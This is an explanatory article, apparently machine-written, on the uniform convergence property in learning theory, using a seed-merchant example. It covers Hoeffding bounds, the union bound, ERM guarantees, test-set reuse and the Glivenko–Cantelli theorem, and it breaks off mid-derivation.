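# The uniform convergence property: a law of large numbers for whole classes of hypotheses

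## From the law of large numbers to the uniform convergence property

In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from examples, a learner picks a rule that fits a finite sample and then relies on it for cases outside the sample. The set of rules the learner may pick from has the uniform convergence property if a single sample size is enough, whatever the source of the data, to make it highly probable that all the rules at once have error rates on the sample close to their long-run error rates. The error rate on the sample is then a good estimate even for a rule that the learner picked by looking at that same sample.

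The first version of the law of large numbers, which concerns one rule at a time, appeared in a book by Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, two researchers at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, extended the law to whole sets of rules. Their paper *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) gives the proofs in full.

### Hypotheses and their errors

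A seed merchant measures the moisture of each seed as a number x between 0 and 1 and wants to predict whether the seed will sprout. The input is x, the label y is 1 if the seed sprouts and 0 if it does not, and the pair z = (x, y) is an example. Suppose that, unknown to the merchant, all values of x between 0 and 1 are equally likely and a seed sprouts exactly when x is at least 0.5.

A sample S = (z_1, …, z_m) consists of m draws from a probability distribution D, here the one just described. D can take any form, and the labels may be partly random, so two seeds with the same reading can turn out differently. However, the draws must be independent, and D must stay the same over time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that independence is a strong assumption that some applications violate. In drug discovery, for example, laboratory tests are expensive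 and chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts a label from an input, and a hypothesis class H is the set of rules open to the learner. The merchant's class might consist of all cut-off rules: for each number t between 0 and 1, the rule "predict that the seed sprouts if x is at least t". A loss function ℓ(h, z) scores the prediction of h on the example z. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Two averages of this loss matter:

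true error: L_D(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h, z) for a fresh z from D

sample error: L_S(h) = (ℓ(h, z_1) + … + ℓ(h, z_m)) / m

The cut-off rule with t = 0.7 is wrong on readings from 0.5 up to 0.7, so its true error is 0.2. Suppose the merchant draws ten seeds, with readings 0.08, 0.17, 0.29, 0.34, 0.46, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68, 0.88 and 0.95. The rule is wrong on three of them (0.55, 0.61 and 0.68), so its sample error is 0.3. The merchant can compute the sample error but not the true error, which depends on D.

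### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

If the merchant chooses a hypothesis h before drawing any seeds, the losses ℓ(h, z_1), …, ℓ(h, z_m) are independent random numbers, each with expected value L_D(h). By the law of large numbers, their average L_S(h) approaches L_D(h). More precisely, for every ε > 0, the probability that |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| exceeds ε tends to 0 as m grows.

Bernoulli considered draws with replacement from a collection of r "fertile" and s "sterile" items, where the chance of a fertile item is p = r/(r + s). Besides proving a limit, he gave an explicit number of draws that suffices for a stated accuracy and level of certainty, as Seneta (2013) stresses in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*. For 30 fertile and 20 sterile items, an error of at most 1/50 and odds of 1,000 to 1, his formula gives about 25,500 draws. This number depends on r and s, but Bernoulli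 wanted to estimate p when it was unknown. Gammerman and Vovk (2015) note in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* that a single number of draws works for every p, which Bernoulli did not know. They repeat a suggestion by Anders Hald, a historian of statistics, that this gap may be one reason why Bernoulli left the book unfinished.

The bare law, without further assumptions, gives no usable sample size. Imagine a loss that equals some large number N with probability 1/N and is 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1, yet a sample much smaller than N will almost certainly contain nothing but zeros and have an average of 0. Since N can be as large as one likes, no sample size is safe for all such losses. The difficulty disappears once the losses lie between 0 and 1. For such losses an inequality that von Luxburg and Schölkopf trace to Herman Chernoff (1952) and, in its general form, to Wassily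 Hoeffding (1963) holds for every distribution and every m:

P(|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Here P is the probability over the draw of the sample. Let X_i be the loss on the i-th example minus the true error, so each X_i has mean zero and varies within an interval of length 1. For any s > 0, the sample error exceeds the true error by at least ε exactly when exp(s(X_1 + … + X_m)) is at least exp(smε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level u > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by u, so the probability of this event is at most exp(−smε) times the mean of exp(s(X_1 + … + X_m)). Because the draws are independent, this mean is a product of m separate means, one for each example. Each is at most exp(s²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma, which gives the bound exp(−smε + ms²/8). The bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²). The same argument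 gives an equal bound for a sample error that is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2. Seneta finds Markov's inequality applied to an exponential in a 1924 paper by Sergei Bernstein, perhaps the first use of this method.

To get a sample size, set the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solve for m:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05 this is ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 examples suffice. Reducing δ to 0.001 only about doubles this number, to 1,521, whereas keeping δ = 0.05 and halving ε to 0.025 quadruples it, to 2,952. The textbook proof of the law through Chebyshev's inequality, which Gammerman and Vovk reproduce, bounds the same probability by 1/(4mε²) and so requires 2,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. For Bernoulli's problem with the 50 items, Hoeffding's inequality requires 9,503 draws, compared with his 25,500 or so, and it can be applied without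 knowing p.

No proof can reduce the failure probability δ to zero, because the sample may be unrepresentative. With probability 1 in 1,024, all ten of the merchant's seeds have readings above 0.5, and a rule that always predicts "sprouts" then has a sample error of 0 but a true error of 0.5.

### A hypothesis chosen after seeing the data

Learners usually look at the sample first and then pick a hypothesis that does well on it. The figure of 738 does not apply to such a hypothesis, because it is for a hypothesis fixed before seeing the sample.

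In the slides for his machine-learning course at Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa first tosses one fair coin ten times. The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024, about 0.1 per cent. He then tosses each of 1,000 fair coins ten times. The chance that at least one coin comes up heads every time is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62 per cent. With 10,000 coins it is above 99.99 per cent. Now let each coin stand for a hypothesis, each toss for an example, and heads for a correct prediction. Every hypothesis then has a true error of 1/2. A learner that picks the best record among the 1,000 will more likely than not choose a hypothesis with a sample error of 0, which is still no better than guesswork on the next example. Each coin obeys Hoeffding's inequality, by which a gap as large as 1/2 between sample error and true error after ten tosses has a probability of at most 2 exp(−5), about 1.3 per cent. A gap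 that is unlikely for any one coin becomes likely for the chosen hypothesis because the learner searches many hypotheses for the best record.

With a rich enough class, the search always succeeds. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the merchant's distribution, stated without the seeds, and consider a rule that repeats the recorded label for any reading in the sample and predicts "sprouts" for every other reading. Its sample error is 0. But the sample contains only finitely many readings, which together have probability zero under D, so on a fresh seed the rule predicts "sprouts" with probability 1 and is wrong half the time. Its true error is therefore 1/2, however many seeds the merchant draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rule with true error 1/2 that the merchant had fixed in advance would have a gap of 1/2 on 738 seeds with probability at most about 10^−160, whereas the memorising rule has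 that gap on every sample.

The proof of the inequality fails at the product step when the learner chooses h from the sample. The loss on each example then depends on the other examples, because they helped determine h. The losses are no longer independent, and their expected value is no longer the true error of the learned hypothesis.

Competent mathematicians once disagreed about this. Gammerman and Vovk recount an argument in the summer of 1965 between Chervonenkis and Yakov Khurgin, a professor at Moscow's oil and gas university, who maintained that a probabilistic statement true of every decision rule must be true of the one the algorithm chose. Chervonenkis answered that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow might be one in 100,000, but it is much higher for someone who goes to a venereal clinic, even though the clinic is also in Moscow. Looking for the best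 decision rule, he said, is like a trip to the clinic. Khurgin objected that Vapnik and Chervonenkis were demanding uniform convergence. Chervonenkis agreed, and this was the first time anyone had used the term in this context.

A sample is bad for a hypothesis h if h's sample error differs from its true error by more than ε. For any fixed h, Hoeffding's inequality shows that bad samples are improbable. But different hypotheses have different bad samples, so a learner who chooses h after seeing the sample S may choose one for which S is bad. Ruling this out requires a sample that is not bad for any hypothesis in the class.

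### The uniform convergence property

The quantity to control is therefore the largest gap anywhere in the class, the uniform deviation:

sup over h in H of |L_S(h) − L_D(h)|

The supremum, sup, is the least number that no gap exceeds, and it equals the maximum when a maximum exists. For the merchant's ten seeds, there is no maximum. Among all the cut-off rules, the gap is widest for cut-offs just above 0.68, where the rule is wrong on three of the ten seeds and its true error is barely more than 0.18. The gap approaches but never reaches 0.12 as the cut-off comes down towards 0.68, because at exactly 0.68 the rule classifies the seed with that reading correctly. The uniform deviation of this sample is therefore 0.12.

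A sample is ε-representative for H if its uniform deviation is at most ε. The merchant's sample is 0.12-representative, and therefore also 0.2-representative, but not 0.1-representative. Whichever cut-off rule the merchant picks, its sample error is within 0.12 of its true error, because no rule's gap exceeds the largest gap in the class. If instead the class consists of all rules on the interval from 0 to 1, then for every sample it contains a rule that is right on every reading in the sample and wrong on every other. That rule has sample error 0 and true error 1, so the uniform deviation is 1 on every sample of every size.

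A hypothesis class H has the uniform convergence property if there is a function m_H(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D, a sample of m ≥ m_H(ε, δ) independent draws from D is ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such function is the sample complexity of uniform convergence for H. For an uncountable class, the uniform deviation may not be a random variable, which leaves its probabilities undefined, so careful authors add a mild measurability condition. According to Gammerman and Vovk, the mathematician Richard Dudley found that the condition in the 1971 paper was not quite sufficient.

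Most of the definition's content is in the order of its quantifiers, which determines what must be fixed before what. The definition appears below next to the two statements about a single hypothesis.

| Statement | What the sample size may depend on | Event that has probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| Law of large numbers | ε, δ, D and h | the one hypothesis h has a gap of at most ε |
| Hoeffding's inequality, losses in [0, 1] | ε and δ | the one hypothesis h has a gap of at most ε |
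| Uniform convergence property | ε, δ and the class H | every hypothesis in H has a gap of at most ε |

Hoeffding's inequality gives one sample size that works for every hypothesis and every distribution, but it doesn't protect against the memoriser. The phrase "for every h" stands outside the probability, so the inequality guarantees only that, for each hypothesis, most samples are good. The uniform convergence property puts the phrase inside the probability, so most samples must be good for all hypotheses at once. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) let the required number of draws depend on the class H, the accuracy and the confidence, but require that number to work for every underlying distribution.

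Convergence of each hypothesis at its own rate is a much weaker property than uniform convergence. Suppose the merchant keeps drawing seeds, and let the k-th memoriser be the rule that stores the labels of the first k seeds and predicts "sprouts" for every other reading. Its sample error on the first m seeds is 0 as long as m is at most k. After that it is wrong on about half of the new seeds, so its sample error is roughly (m − k)/(2m), which is k/(2m) below its true error of 1/2. Reducing this gap to 0.05 takes about 10k seeds, which is 100 seeds for the tenth memoriser and 10,000 for the thousandth. Each memoriser's gap tends to 0 as m grows, but no sample size makes all the gaps small at once, because after m seeds every memoriser with k ≥ m still has a gap of 1/2.

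The requirement that one sample size work for every distribution also excludes some classes. Suppose the merchant's instrument can display only k different readings, all equally likely, and let H again contain every possible rule. For a fixed k, H amounts to 2^k different rules, so a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of the error of each one. But a sample of m seeds includes at most m of the k readings, so the rule that is right on those and wrong on the rest has a sample error of 0 and a true error of at least 1 − m/k. To reduce the uniform deviation to 0.05, the merchant needs at least 950 seeds when k is 1,000, and at least 950,000 when k is a million. Since k has no upper limit, no single sample size is adequate for all these distributions, and H does not have the uniform convergence property.

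### A class of events judged from one sample

Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated the problem in terms of events and did not mention learners or hypotheses. Their 1971 paper begins with Bernoulli's theorem that the relative frequency of an event in a series of independent trials converges to the event's probability. They then note that many applications require judging the probabilities of a whole class of events "from one and the same sample", so they ask when the maximum difference, over the class, between relative frequency and probability tends to zero in probability as the number of trials grows. In learning, each hypothesis h corresponds to the event that h errs. The relative frequency of this event in the sample is L_S(h), its probability is L_D(h), and the maximum difference over the class is the uniform deviation.

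Vapnik and Chervonenkis were nonetheless motivated by learning. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points to their three-page announcement of the results, published in 1968. Its introduction already describes a uniform law of large numbers as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". Several groups at the Moscow institute were working on pattern recognition at the time.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis warn that uniform convergence can fail even in very simple examples, so they look for criteria. One of the classes in their paper, all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, does not meet their sufficient condition, and convergence does fail for it when the data are uniformly distributed. Given l sample points, surround each one with an open interval of length 0.01/l. The union of these intervals is an open set that contains the entire sample, so its relative frequency is 1, while its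 probability is at most 0.01. The same construction works for any l and with any positive number in place of 0.01, so the maximum difference never drops below 1.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis begin with a fixed distribution and ask whether the maximum difference vanishes under it, whereas the definition above covers all distributions at once. A class can therefore pass their test under one distribution and fail it under another. Their 1971 paper gives a sufficient condition that does not depend on the distribution, and a necessary and sufficient condition that does. Gammerman and Vovk distinguish Bernoulli's convergence, which is uniform over distributions for a single event, though he did not know it, from the convergence that Vapnik and Chervonenkis studied, which is uniform over events for a single distribution. The uniform convergence property requires uniformity over both at once. Vapnik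 and Chervonenkis come closer to this when they consider practical use and look for a number of trials after which, with probability at least 1 − η, all the relative frequencies in the class lie within ε of their probabilities. Under the distribution-free condition, such a number exists, and one can calculate it without knowing the distribution.

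## How the property gives a learning guarantee, worked for a finite class

The uniform convergence property guarantees accurate estimates of error, but a learner also has to choose a hypothesis. The simplest way is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a hypothesis h_S with the lowest sample error in the class. On the merchant's ten seeds, every cut-off above 0.46 and up to 0.55 makes no mistakes, so ERM may return any of them. A three-line argument bounds how much worse h_S can be than the best hypothesis in the class.

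### From accurate estimates to a good choice

Suppose that the sample S is ε/2-representative for H, so that no hypothesis in H has a gap above ε/2. Let h be any hypothesis in H. Then:

L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε/2, because S is ε/2-representative and h_S belongs to H

L_S(h_S) ≤ L_S(h), because no hypothesis in H has a lower sample error than h_S

L_S(h) ≤ L_D(h) + ε/2, because S is ε/2-representative and h belongs to H

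Chaining the three lines gives L_D(h_S) ≤ L_D(h) + ε. Since h was arbitrary, the true error of h_S is within ε of the lowest true error in the class. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) bases its account of learning by uniform convergence on this lemma.

The allowance of ε/2 appears twice because the sample can make both the chosen rule look better than it is and the best rule look worse than it is. The merchant's ten seeds are 0.12-representative, and the best cut-off, 0.5, has a true error of 0, so by the lemma every ERM cut-off has a true error of at most 0.24. In fact, none has a true error above 0.05.

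The guarantee extends beyond ERM because an ε/2-representative sample covers every hypothesis in the class. Finding an exact minimiser can take far too long, and practical algorithms often stop at a hypothesis h whose sample error is η above the lowest. The second line of the proof then gains a term η, and the conclusion becomes L_D(h) ≤ min L_D + ε + η. If the merchant's search stops at a cut-off whose sample error is 0.03 above the lowest, the bound on its true error rises by 0.03. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, call a rule an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser if its expected excess in sample error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. When the class has the uniform convergence property, every such rule finds hypotheses whose true error approaches the best in the class. Even if an algorithm doesn't minimise sample error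 at all, a representative sample ensures that the sample error of the hypothesis it returns is within ε/2 of the true error.

### Agnostic PAC learnability

The lemma concerns one sample. To turn it into a statement about learning, one needs a definition of successful learning, and the usual one is agnostic PAC learnability. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct". A class H is agnostically PAC learnable if there are a function m_H(ε, δ) and a learning algorithm such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every distribution D, the algorithm, run on m ≥ m_H(ε, δ) independent draws from D, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h with

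L_D(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of L_D(h′) + ε

"Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning in 1984, assumed that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, an assumption known as realisability. The agnostic version, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit to David Haussler (1992), drops this assumption and requires only that the learner's error be close to the lowest in the class. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in a reasonable time, whereas this definition limits only the number of examples.

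If H has the uniform convergence property with sample complexity m_UC, then H is agnostic PAC learnable by ERM. Draw at least m_UC(ε/2, δ) examples. With probability at least 1 − δ the sample is ε/2-representative, and on every such sample ERM returns a hypothesis whose risk is within ε of the best in H. Hence m_H(ε, δ) ≤ m_UC(ε/2, δ). *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (Wu, 2019) explains that for yes-or-no labels, agnostic PAC learnability also implies uniform convergence. Some more general problems are learnable without the property.

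### The union bound

Every finite class has the property, provided that the losses lie between 0 and 1. The proof adds one step to Hoeffding's inequality. For each hypothesis h, let B_h be the set of samples that are bad for h. A sample fails to be ε-representative exactly when it lies in at least one of these sets. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Each B_h has probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²), so

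P(some h in H has a gap above ε) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²)

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

Nothing in this formula depends on D, so one sample size works for every distribution, as the property requires.

Suppose the merchant considers only the thousand cut-offs 0.001, 0.002, and so on up to 1. With 738 seeds, each cut-off has a gap above 0.05 with probability at most 0.05. Adding a thousand such probabilities gives 50, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. With 2,120 seeds, each individual probability falls below 0.00005 and the sum below 0.05. The union bound requires a much smaller failure probability for each rule, but this takes relatively few extra seeds because Hoeffding's bound on that probability shrinks exponentially in m. Each tenfold increase in the number of rules requires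 only 461 more seeds.

The table gives sample sizes for ε = δ = 0.05. The figures in the last column are about four times as large because ERM needs an ε/2-representative sample, and halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample size.

| Number of hypotheses | Examples for every gap to be at most 0.05 | Examples for ERM to come within 0.05 of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | no choice to make |
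| 1,000 | 2,120 | 8,478 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 14,004 |
| 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 5,174 | 20,696 |

The union bound is exact only when no two of the bad events can happen together. For Abu-Mostafa's 1,000 coins, it bounds the chance that at least one coin shows ten heads at 1,000/1,024, or 98 per cent, while the true chance is 62 per cent. The overcount is much worse when hypotheses are similar. The cut-offs 0.500 and 0.501 disagree on one seed in a thousand, so a sample that is bad for one is very likely to be bad for the other, but the union bound adds both probabilities in full.

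Reducing this overcount requires information beyond |H|, because |H| does not measure how much the rules' errors overlap. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) constructs a problem in which the rules err independently given the label, and there a bound of this type is almost exact. If all the rules are identical, the sample size for a single hypothesis is enough.

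### Sharing the failure probability unevenly

Nothing obliges the learner to allow each hypothesis the same share of δ. Before seeing the data, assign each h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). The union bound still gives a total of at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

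Langford calls this result, in a slightly sharper form, the Occam's Razor bound. Suppose the merchant suspects that the true cut-off is a round number, and gives half of the total weight to the ten cut-offs with a single decimal and half to the other 990. With 2,120 seeds and δ = 0.05, the margin for a round cut-off is 0.038, against 0.048 under equal weights. The margin for the others rises only to 0.050, so the merchant loses little if the suspicion is wrong.

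The class can also be countably infinite, since infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1. However, the margin now differs between hypotheses and has no upper limit over an infinite class, so the bound does not establish the uniform convergence property. A natural choice is to write each hypothesis in a fixed code and set P(h) to 2^(−L), where L is the length of its code in bits. Hypotheses with shorter codes then have narrower margins. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, applies this idea to neural networks by using the size of the stored model file as the length.

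### Counting the bits of a model

The merchant's full class has a cut-off for every real number between 0 and 1, so |H| is infinite and the formula fails. However, a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A model with k parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32k) settings, and the logarithm of that number is only about 22.2k. The formula becomes

m ≥ (22.2k + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

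For ε = 0.05 this comes to about 4,436 examples for each parameter, or 139 for each bit, plus the 738 needed for a single hypothesis. The last row of the table above shows a cut-off rule, which has one parameter. A model with 1,000 parameters needs about 4.4 million examples for every gap to be at most 0.05, and about 17.7 million for ERM to come within 0.05 of the best.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the discretisation trick and recommend it for rough estimates. For d parameters stored as 64-bit numbers, they give a sample size for ERM of (128d + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε². With natural logarithms throughout, the coefficient of d is about 88.7, so their sample size is sufficient but larger than necessary.

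One drawback of the trick, as they point out, is that the answer depends on how the machine represents numbers. Moving the merchant's cut-off from 32 to 64 bits raises the number of seeds needed from 5,174 to 9,611, although the extra digits hardly change any prediction. If the instrument displays readings to three decimals, the extra digits change no predictions, because every cut-off above 0.499 and up to 0.500 classifies all seeds identically. The 2^64 possible stored values then give only about a thousand different rules.

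For large models, the bound requires impractically many examples. Sutherland (2023), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, considers neural networks that occupy 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. To guarantee that ERM comes within 0.2 of the best network of that size, with a probability of only one half, the bound requires about 27.7 billion examples. She notes that 100 megabytes is relatively small, and attributes the excess to overcounting in the union bound, which treats two networks as entirely separate hypotheses even if they differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also interprets log|H| as the length of a description of one member of the class, and judges it too crude for networks with real-valued weights.

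Rounding can also change the problem. *Why ReLU?* (2026) describes a class and a distribution for which a constant number of examples is enough when the computer uses exact real numbers, but the number needed grows at least in proportion to q when it rounds to q bits. Results about an idealised class with real parameters therefore may not hold for the version on the machine, and the bit count applies only to the machine version.

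### Held-out test sets

The simplest and most common use of these bounds is with a held-out test set. A practitioner sets aside part of the data, trains a model on the rest, and measures the model's error on the test set. Because the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test set, it counts as a class with one hypothesis, however large the class it came from and however it was trained. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error within √(ln(40)/20,000), or about 0.014, of the test error with probability at least 95%.

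Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate of one half. For yes-or-no losses, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, so a computer can calculate the margin exactly. Langford's example is a forecaster that errs on 38 of 100 days. At 90 per cent confidence, the inequality gives a range of 0.26 to 0.50 for its true error, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. The two methods differ far more, in proportion, when the error rate is near zero. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, the exact calculation limits its true error to 0.0003 at 95 per cent confidence, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.012.

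The drawback is that test examples can't be used for training. Langford notes that for some problems a few more training examples would reduce the true error from 0.5 to 0, which is a reason to want bounds that can be computed from the training examples themselves.

### Using a test set more than once

If a practitioner fixes k models before comparing them on one test set, the models form a finite class of size k. With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error for a thousand models is ±0.023, not much wider than the ±0.014 for one. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated how many models could be compared on the 50,000-image test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, if every estimate is to be within 0.01 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound allows about 550.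 Using exact binomial probabilities instead, and assuming that each model is right 75.6 per cent of the time, they got 257,397.

They also measured the effect of the overcount for 66 published ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if they had erred independently. A union bound that accounts for this similarity allows about four times as many models.

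In practice, people don't fix all their models beforehand. They see a score, change the model and try again, so later models depend on the test set. Suppose someone submits 1,000 models that guess yes or no at random for each of 10,000 test examples, reverses every model that scores below one half, and takes a majority vote. The vote will be right on about 60 per cent of the test set but only 50 per cent of new examples. The margin of ±0.023 does not apply to the vote, because it was not among the 1,000 models. The vote belongs to a larger finite class, which contains one vote for each way of keeping or reversing the 1,000 models. That class has 2^1,000 members, and its margin is ±0.19.

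In general, the margin for k models fixed in advance is of the order of √(ln k / m), while an adaptive strategy of this kind can produce a gap of the order of √(k/m). In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) describe the adaptive guarantee as exponentially worse in k. The loss occurs only because the analyst may submit any model. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that it makes no difference whether the analyst chooses adaptively if the test set is large enough to be ε-representative for a class containing every model the analyst could submit.

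The union bound can cover adaptive choice without any such class, because it can run over everything that the analyst might have been told. Dwork and colleagues observe that if k bits describe all the answers so far, the next step can depend on the test set in at most 2^k ways. Suppose an analyst submits ten models in turn, with a fixed plan for reacting to each answer, and wants all ten estimates to be within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If each answer is only "pass" or "fail", the plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible models, and 2,124 test examples are enough. If each answer is the exact score on m test examples, it can take m + 1 values, and the same method requires about 18,400 examples. Using a fresh test set for every model, the baseline in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), would take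 fewer, about 12,000 in total.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply this kind of accounting to testing AI agents that modify themselves. In each round the agent proposes up to K modifications and learns only which one, if any, the test procedure accepted. After t − 1 rounds with p acceptances there are C(t−1, p) · K^p possible histories, where C(t−1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds. Their procedure divides the permitted failure probability α among all comparisons under all these histories, with smaller shares for later rounds. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted modification is then a true improvement on the distribution of tasks. They ran 200 rounds with up to eight proposals each, on a fixed test set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Up to 20.7 per cent of the modifications accepted under existing procedures were not true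 improvements, compared with none under theirs. The drawback is that a late modification must be a larger improvement to pass.

Public benchmarks have held up better than the worst case would suggest. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that replications with fresh images largely preserved the ranking of vision models, and that a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers react mainly to clear new records and so learn little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi show that, with a fixed number of scoring criteria, the number of test examples needed to track the best score among k adaptive submissions at a fixed accuracy grows like log k. This protection ends if the number of criteria grows like log k and users may weight them as they please, because the number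 of examples needed then rises to the order of √k. In their attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95 per cent of trials when the feedback covered several criteria, and in 49 per cent when it was a single score. These attacks were deliberate, and it remains an open question how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

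### Misreadings of the guarantee

A learner that comes within 0.05 of the best hypothesis in its class may still be bad. If the merchant allows only cut-offs of 0.7 or more, the best of them has a true error of 0.2, so the guarantee is only that the learner's true error is at most 0.25. Textbooks split the error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest true error in the class, or in Sutherland's usage the excess of that error over the Bayes error, which is the lowest any rule could achieve. The estimation error is the amount by which the chosen hypothesis's true error exceeds the lowest in the class. More data reduces only the estimation error. A larger class can reduce the approximation error, but it takes more data to keep the estimation error down. The merchant can still detect a poor class, because on an ε/2-representative sample every hypothesis's sample error is within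 ε/2 of its true error. If the seeds form such a sample for ε = 0.05, every cut-off of 0.7 or more has a sample error of at least 0.175.

Both kinds of error refer to the distribution D that produced the sample, so the guarantee no longer holds if D changes. Suppose the merchant learns a cut-off of 0.5 from this year's seeds, but next year's seeds sprout only at readings of 0.6 or more. The rule is then wrong on a tenth of next year's seeds, and the merchant could not have discovered this from any number of this year's. Langford calls independent draws from D the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and notes that even his weather example satisfies it imperfectly, because neighbouring days resemble one another. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet by closely following the original procedure, models generally scored lower than on the original test set, although Mania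 and colleagues report that the models that did better on the old set still did better on the new ones.

For some purposes, a one-sided bound is enough. To certify that a chosen rule is not much worse than it looks, it is enough that no rule in the class looks much better than it is. This removes the factor 2 inside the logarithm and reduces the 2,120 seeds for a thousand cut-offs to 1,981. ERM needs this bound for the whole class and the opposite bound only for the best hypothesis in the class, because a bad rule that looks even worse than it is does no harm. Sutherland counts only these |H| + 1 events, which replaces 2|H| with |H| + 1 in the formula and lowers the 8,478 seeds for ERM to 7,924.

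The learner needs far fewer examples when it finds a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample. A rule with a true error above ε gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). By the union bound, if m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε, the probability that any such rule in the class gets every example right is at most δ. For a thousand cut-offs and ε = δ = 0.05, 199 seeds are enough.

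## The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem and the kinds of Glivenko–Cantelli class

The union bound gives no sample size for the merchant's full class of cut-offs, because that class is infinite. But a uniform law for an infinite class of this kind predates Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work by more than thirty years. In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Paolo Cantelli published papers with the same title in the same volume of an Italian actuarial journal. They asked whether a sample reveals the whole of an unknown distribution, and were not concerned with prediction.

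### The theorem of 1933

The distribution function F(t) of a random reading x is the probability that x is at most t. The sample distribution function F_m(t) is the fraction of the first m readings that are at most t, so it is a staircase that rises by 1/m at each reading. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem holds for independent draws from any distribution on the real line. With probability one,

sup over t of |F_m(t) − F(t)| → 0 as m → ∞

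The merchant's readings have F(t) = t for t between 0 and 1. For the ten seeds, the gap is widest at t = 0.68, where eight of the ten readings are at most t, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.68 = 0.12.

For a single t, the theorem is just the strong law of large numbers, by which a sample average converges to its expected value with probability one. The proof extends this to all t by comparing each t with a finite grid. Take a whole number k, and for j = 1, …, k − 1 let t_j be the smallest t at which F(t) reaches j/k. If F is continuous, F(t_j) is exactly j/k. Set t_0 = −∞ and t_k = +∞, where F and F_m agree. Every t lies between some t_j and t_(j+1), and neither F nor F_m ever decreases, so

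F_m(t) − F(t) ≤ F_m(t_(j+1)) − F(t_j) = F_m(t_(j+1)) − F(t_(j+1)) + 1/k

F(t) − F_m(t) ≤ F(t_(j+1)) − F_m(t_j) = F(t_j) − F_m(t_j) + 1/k

The gap at t therefore exceeds the largest gap on the grid by at most 1/k. By the strong law, the gap at each of the k − 1 grid points tends to 0 with probability one, and so does the largest of them, because there are finitely many. The largest gap over all t is then at most 1/k in the limit, and since k is arbitrary, it tends to 0. If F has jumps, the same argument works if we also track the fraction of readings strictly below each t_j, which only doubles the number of averages.

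### From distribution functions to cut-off rules

The theorem is a uniform law for a class of events. Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the events "x ≤ t" rays, and F_m(t) and F(t) are the relative frequency and the probability of a ray. The error of a cut-off rule is not quite the probability of a ray, because it also involves the label. The rule "predict that the seed sprouts if x is at least t" is wrong in two situations, so its true error is

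L_D(h_t) = P(x < t and y = 1) + P(x ≥ t and y = 0)

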